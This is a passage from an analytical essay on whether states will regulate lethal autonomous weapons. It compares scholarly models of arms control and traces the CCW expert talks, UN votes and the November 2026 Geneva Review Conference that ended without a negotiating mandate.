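| Enough states are committed | Against: few support a ban, and major powers show no sign of joining |

The availability of substitutes, one of the six factors, helps explain the ban on blinding lasers. Armies could give up lasers that blind permanently because they could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. A navy cannot so easily replace a machine that reacts faster than a person. Crootof therefore thought the laser ban was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Watts's trait of effectiveness covers what a weapon can do, but not whether another weapon could do the same job.

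Crootof also pointed out that a ban with a broad definition of autonomy would deter states from ratifying it, while a very narrow definition might attract more states but restrict little. She cited the researcher Nicolas Marsh, who had noticed another difficulty. Campaigners object that machines cannot make human moral judgements, but a ban limited to machines that reason as well as people might cover only those that can.

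Even a clear definition might be hard to enforce. Reports conflicted over how autonomous South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot was, and outsiders could not easily check which were right. Only the state using such a weapon may know whether a human approved each shot.

The model has its own weaknesses. Crootof did not weigh the factors against each other, and she called state commitment the best indicator of success. But commitment is close to the outcome a forecaster is trying to predict, and it does little to explain why some governments commit and others do not.

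She was more hopeful than Watts about rules short of a ban and urged states to begin regulating immediately. She favoured a framework treaty that states could extend with protocols as the technology changed, along with national laws and informal guidance.

### Desirability and feasibility

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built on both earlier models. They separated desirability, whether states want a limit, from feasibility, whether states can make it work, and thought arms control had the best chance when both were high.

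Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and disruption of the political or social order. Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- States can agree on a clear line between what they allow and what they forbid.
- Armies can obey the rule in practice.
- Each state can check whether the others comply.
- The agreement needs the cooperation of only a few states.

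Separating whether states want limits from whether limits are workable helps with the disagreement over disruptiveness. A disruptive weapon gives powerful states a reason to want limits, as the West Point authors argued, but those limits may still be unworkable. Watts's examples of failed regulation are therefore consistent with states strongly wanting to regulate.

Scharre and Lamberth also explained restraint over gas differently from Watts. He stressed the weapon's weakness, while they argued that it has real military value because it forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. They thought most states refrain from using it because of the suffering it causes and because they fear that an enemy would respond in kind. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success, and that fear of retaliation mattered much more.

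Mutual restraint of this kind requires each side to know what the other is doing, which is particularly hard with autonomous weapons. Two missiles can look identical even if only one can choose its own target. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could change it as soon as they left. Inspections might also reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to a rival.

Scharre and Lamberth suggested ways around this, each with a drawback. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they used. Inspectors could check a drone's size and weapons more easily than its software, but armies would also have to give up remotely piloted ones. States could instead regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how an uncrewed warship acts near other vessels, though a software update could change that behaviour too. Controls on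 advanced computer chips might work while only a few companies and countries can make the chips.

Another difficulty is that a limit on the military use of artificial intelligence would probably need the cooperation of many governments, because the technology is widely available and has many civilian uses. Many Cold War agreements had complicated rules, but only two governments had to accept them.

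Scharre and Lamberth's findings on compliance also suggest that the rules on autonomous weapons that governments are most willing to sign may be the hardest to keep in wartime. States that cannot agree on a ban might settle for limits on use, which Watts found they accept more readily for weapons they have already deployed. But Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans tend to work better in war, because soldiers and their enemies can easily recognise a breach. Limits on submarines and bombing allowed some attacks and prohibited others, and armed forces abandoned them under the pressures of fighting.

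## How the prediction has fared, 2016 to November 2026

Ten years after Watts published his forecast, states have adopted neither a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons nor any other treaty specific to them. The forecast was right, even if "the immediate future" is taken to mean the whole decade. It is harder to say whether it was right for the reasons he gave, because the talks could have stalled over matters that have little to do with the weapons themselves.

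### A decade of expert talks

In December 2016 the CCW's parties replaced their informal meetings with a formal expert group open to them all, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot pass responsibility for using them to a machine. In 2023 the group added that armies must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war.

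Governments gave up nothing by agreeing to this, since they already had the same duties for every weapon. Such texts also leave each state to judge its own conduct, as do the general principles Watts described.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group the harder task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. According to a Dutch government briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties wanted a report by the end of 2026, preferably by the end of 2025.

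The group's Dutch chair wrote a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

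The report contains a working description of the weapon, which the parties lacked in 2016. The description covers a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, unless the person planning the attack has chosen the specific target and time. Under the report, states should use such weapons within a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They should also be able to switch the weapon off where feasible.

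The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general law and had not agreed on any prohibitions. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second proposal had wide support but is not in the final text. The West Point authors had named disagreement over definitions as an obstacle to a treaty. The experts have now agreed on a description but still disagree over binding limits.

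Governments were freer to show their preferences in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument". The opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). China abstained.

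These votes overstate the support for a treaty. Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone, and "an instrument" can mean a set of voluntary guidelines.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

At their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the CCW's parties had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document, which it said governments could update easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

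| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Support for binding rules was broad. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo also put the number at nearly 100. The convention has 128 parties.

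Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates carried on informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States as other governments that resisted binding rules.

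In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part of Schialer's proposal. On Friday afternoon they considered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later dropped the presumption.

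At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

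Under the final decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that specifies how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days in 2027, in March and from late August to early September, and for another ten in 2028, when its report is due. Because the group must adopt that report by consensus, any government that opposes a protocol can block a recommendation to adopt one.

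Most campaigners called this a failure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Stop Killer Robots on the "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put off the decision for two more years. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concluded that governments serious about such rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

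Officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

The mandates offer some support for the officials. From 2024 to 2026 the experts collected elements for a possible instrument, and now they have to write it. The United States did not get the five-year timetable it wanted or a decision that the text would be non-binding. But the conference returned the hardest dispute of the past decade, over whether new rules should be binding, to a group in which the same governments hold the same veto. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, the parties would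 still have to adopt it and then individually ratify it.

### What has changed since 2016

In 2016 Watts saw uncertainty about whether autonomous weapons would be effective as a sign that states would resist regulation. Some of that uncertainty has gone. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, which suggests that it expects the weapons to be useful. The American position on regulation has also hardened. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but against the one in 2026. This is what one would expect if growing confidence in a weapon makes governments less willing to limit it. However, the United States also changed presidents between the two votes, so the shift may owe more to politics than to anything the Pentagon learned about the weapons.

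The evidence on deployment comes largely from campaigners, who, according to Stanciuc, say that armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Campaigners have an interest in making the problem look urgent, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose a drone's target. But activists also told the Associated Press that armies had used such drones only in select instances and had not rolled them out widely, which is more believable because it weakens their case for urgency.

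If it is accurate, armies in 2026 were close to the stage at which Neil Renic thought regulation most likely to succeed. The threat was no longer speculative, and few forces yet depended on the weapons that worry campaigners most. Good timing may help a treaty, but governments that wanted the weapons still objected, and states could not agree to negotiate.

Campaigners have made more progress with public opinion. Pope Leo XIV and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for binding rules before the conference. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international agreement to control AI weapons, and Løvold reports similar results for France and Germany. The 94 per cent is not comparable with the 61 per cent who opposed using autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, because people can want controls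 on a weapon without wanting to give it up.

Yet the British government was among those that resisted binding rules in Geneva, if the EU diplomats are right. France and Germany also softened their positions. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that in October they had joined 50 states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate. At the conference, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a protocol. Almost everyone may favour a treaty when a pollster asks, but a government risks little by ignoring them if few people vote on the issue. A survey that counts supporters also does not measure how strongly they feel, and notoriety in Watts's sense depends on disgust, which campaigners against landmines could arouse with photographs of the injured.

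The other traits, including medical compatibility, have changed less.

### The weapon or the veto

Because every party to the CCW has a veto, the talks might have failed whatever weapon they concerned. The parties adopted their last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. Anyone who predicted each year since then that they would not adopt another would have been right every time, without knowing anything about weapons. The lack of a new protocol is therefore only weak evidence for Watts's forecast.

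Much of the obstruction also extended beyond autonomous weapons. The conference could not agree on rules of procedure or formally review how the convention and its existing protocols were working. The parties' 2025 annual meeting had lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will noted, because delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

The veto is not a complete explanation. The same parties, under the same rule, banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the restrictions on mines in 1996. The consensus rule lets a single government block a treaty, but it does not explain why a government objects to regulating one weapon and not another. Relations between the major powers were also much better in the mid-1990s, so the timing, as well as the lasers' traits, may have helped the ban pass.

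The veto also does not explain why supporters have not written a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and by 2026 it had the support of nearly 100 governments. Russia could not have stopped those governments from negotiating among themselves at any time.

Their reluctance makes sense if the weapon is valuable. 日本時事新聞 points out that China, North Korea, Russia and the United States might all stay out of a treaty, which would then bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A government can give up a weapon of doubtful use without worrying much about who else does so, but if the weapon could decide a battle, it will want its rivals to be bound too, and that keeps it in a forum where those rivals have a veto. On this reading, effectiveness does explain part of the deadlock, because it makes the supporters of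 a treaty unwilling to negotiate elsewhere.

Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, gives drafting and timing more weight than Watts did. In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, she reviews each of the CCW's protocols. She thinks the bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers worked because states drew a narrow, technically clear line early. The rules on incendiary weapons cover only munitions "primarily designed" to burn, and governments have argued ever since about which munitions qualify. She recommends banning autonomous weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control, and limiting the rest.

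Nunn's examples do not show whether bans succeed because of good drafting or weak demand. The weapons with the clearest bans are also ones that armies had little use for, so Watts's traits explain the same successes. Nunn's account is more useful on what to do when a ban is unattainable. The protocol on explosive remnants does not ban any weapon, but it requires states to record, mark and clear what they leave behind. She suggests similar duties for autonomous weapons, such as keeping logs that investigators can examine after civilians die. Governments that reject a ban might accept these duties because they would keep the weapons.

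### Nuclear weapons, mines and cluster munitions since 2015

Treaties on other weapons also test the model. In July 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, negotiated under the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The treaty came into force in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

The traits Watts identifies point to that refusal, but so would almost any theory of international politics. The treaty is more informative about what happens without a veto, because its supporters got their text and the governments that own the weapon carried on as before. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW could end the same way, and people would then disagree about whether it was "meaningfully ratified".

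The landmine ban has lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. All five border Russia, and they reconsidered these weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Watts counted later abandonment as a form of resistance, and he had judged landmines effective, so the withdrawals partly support his view. But his model did not identify these countries as likely to leave. They had destroyed their stocks, as the treaty required, and no longer depended on mines. Mines still caused the same injuries and had the same reputation. But the threat from a neighbour had changed, which made mines worth more to these five governments than to the many that stayed in the treaty. A forecaster therefore cannot judge effectiveness from the weapon alone, because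 it depends partly on who expects to fight whom.
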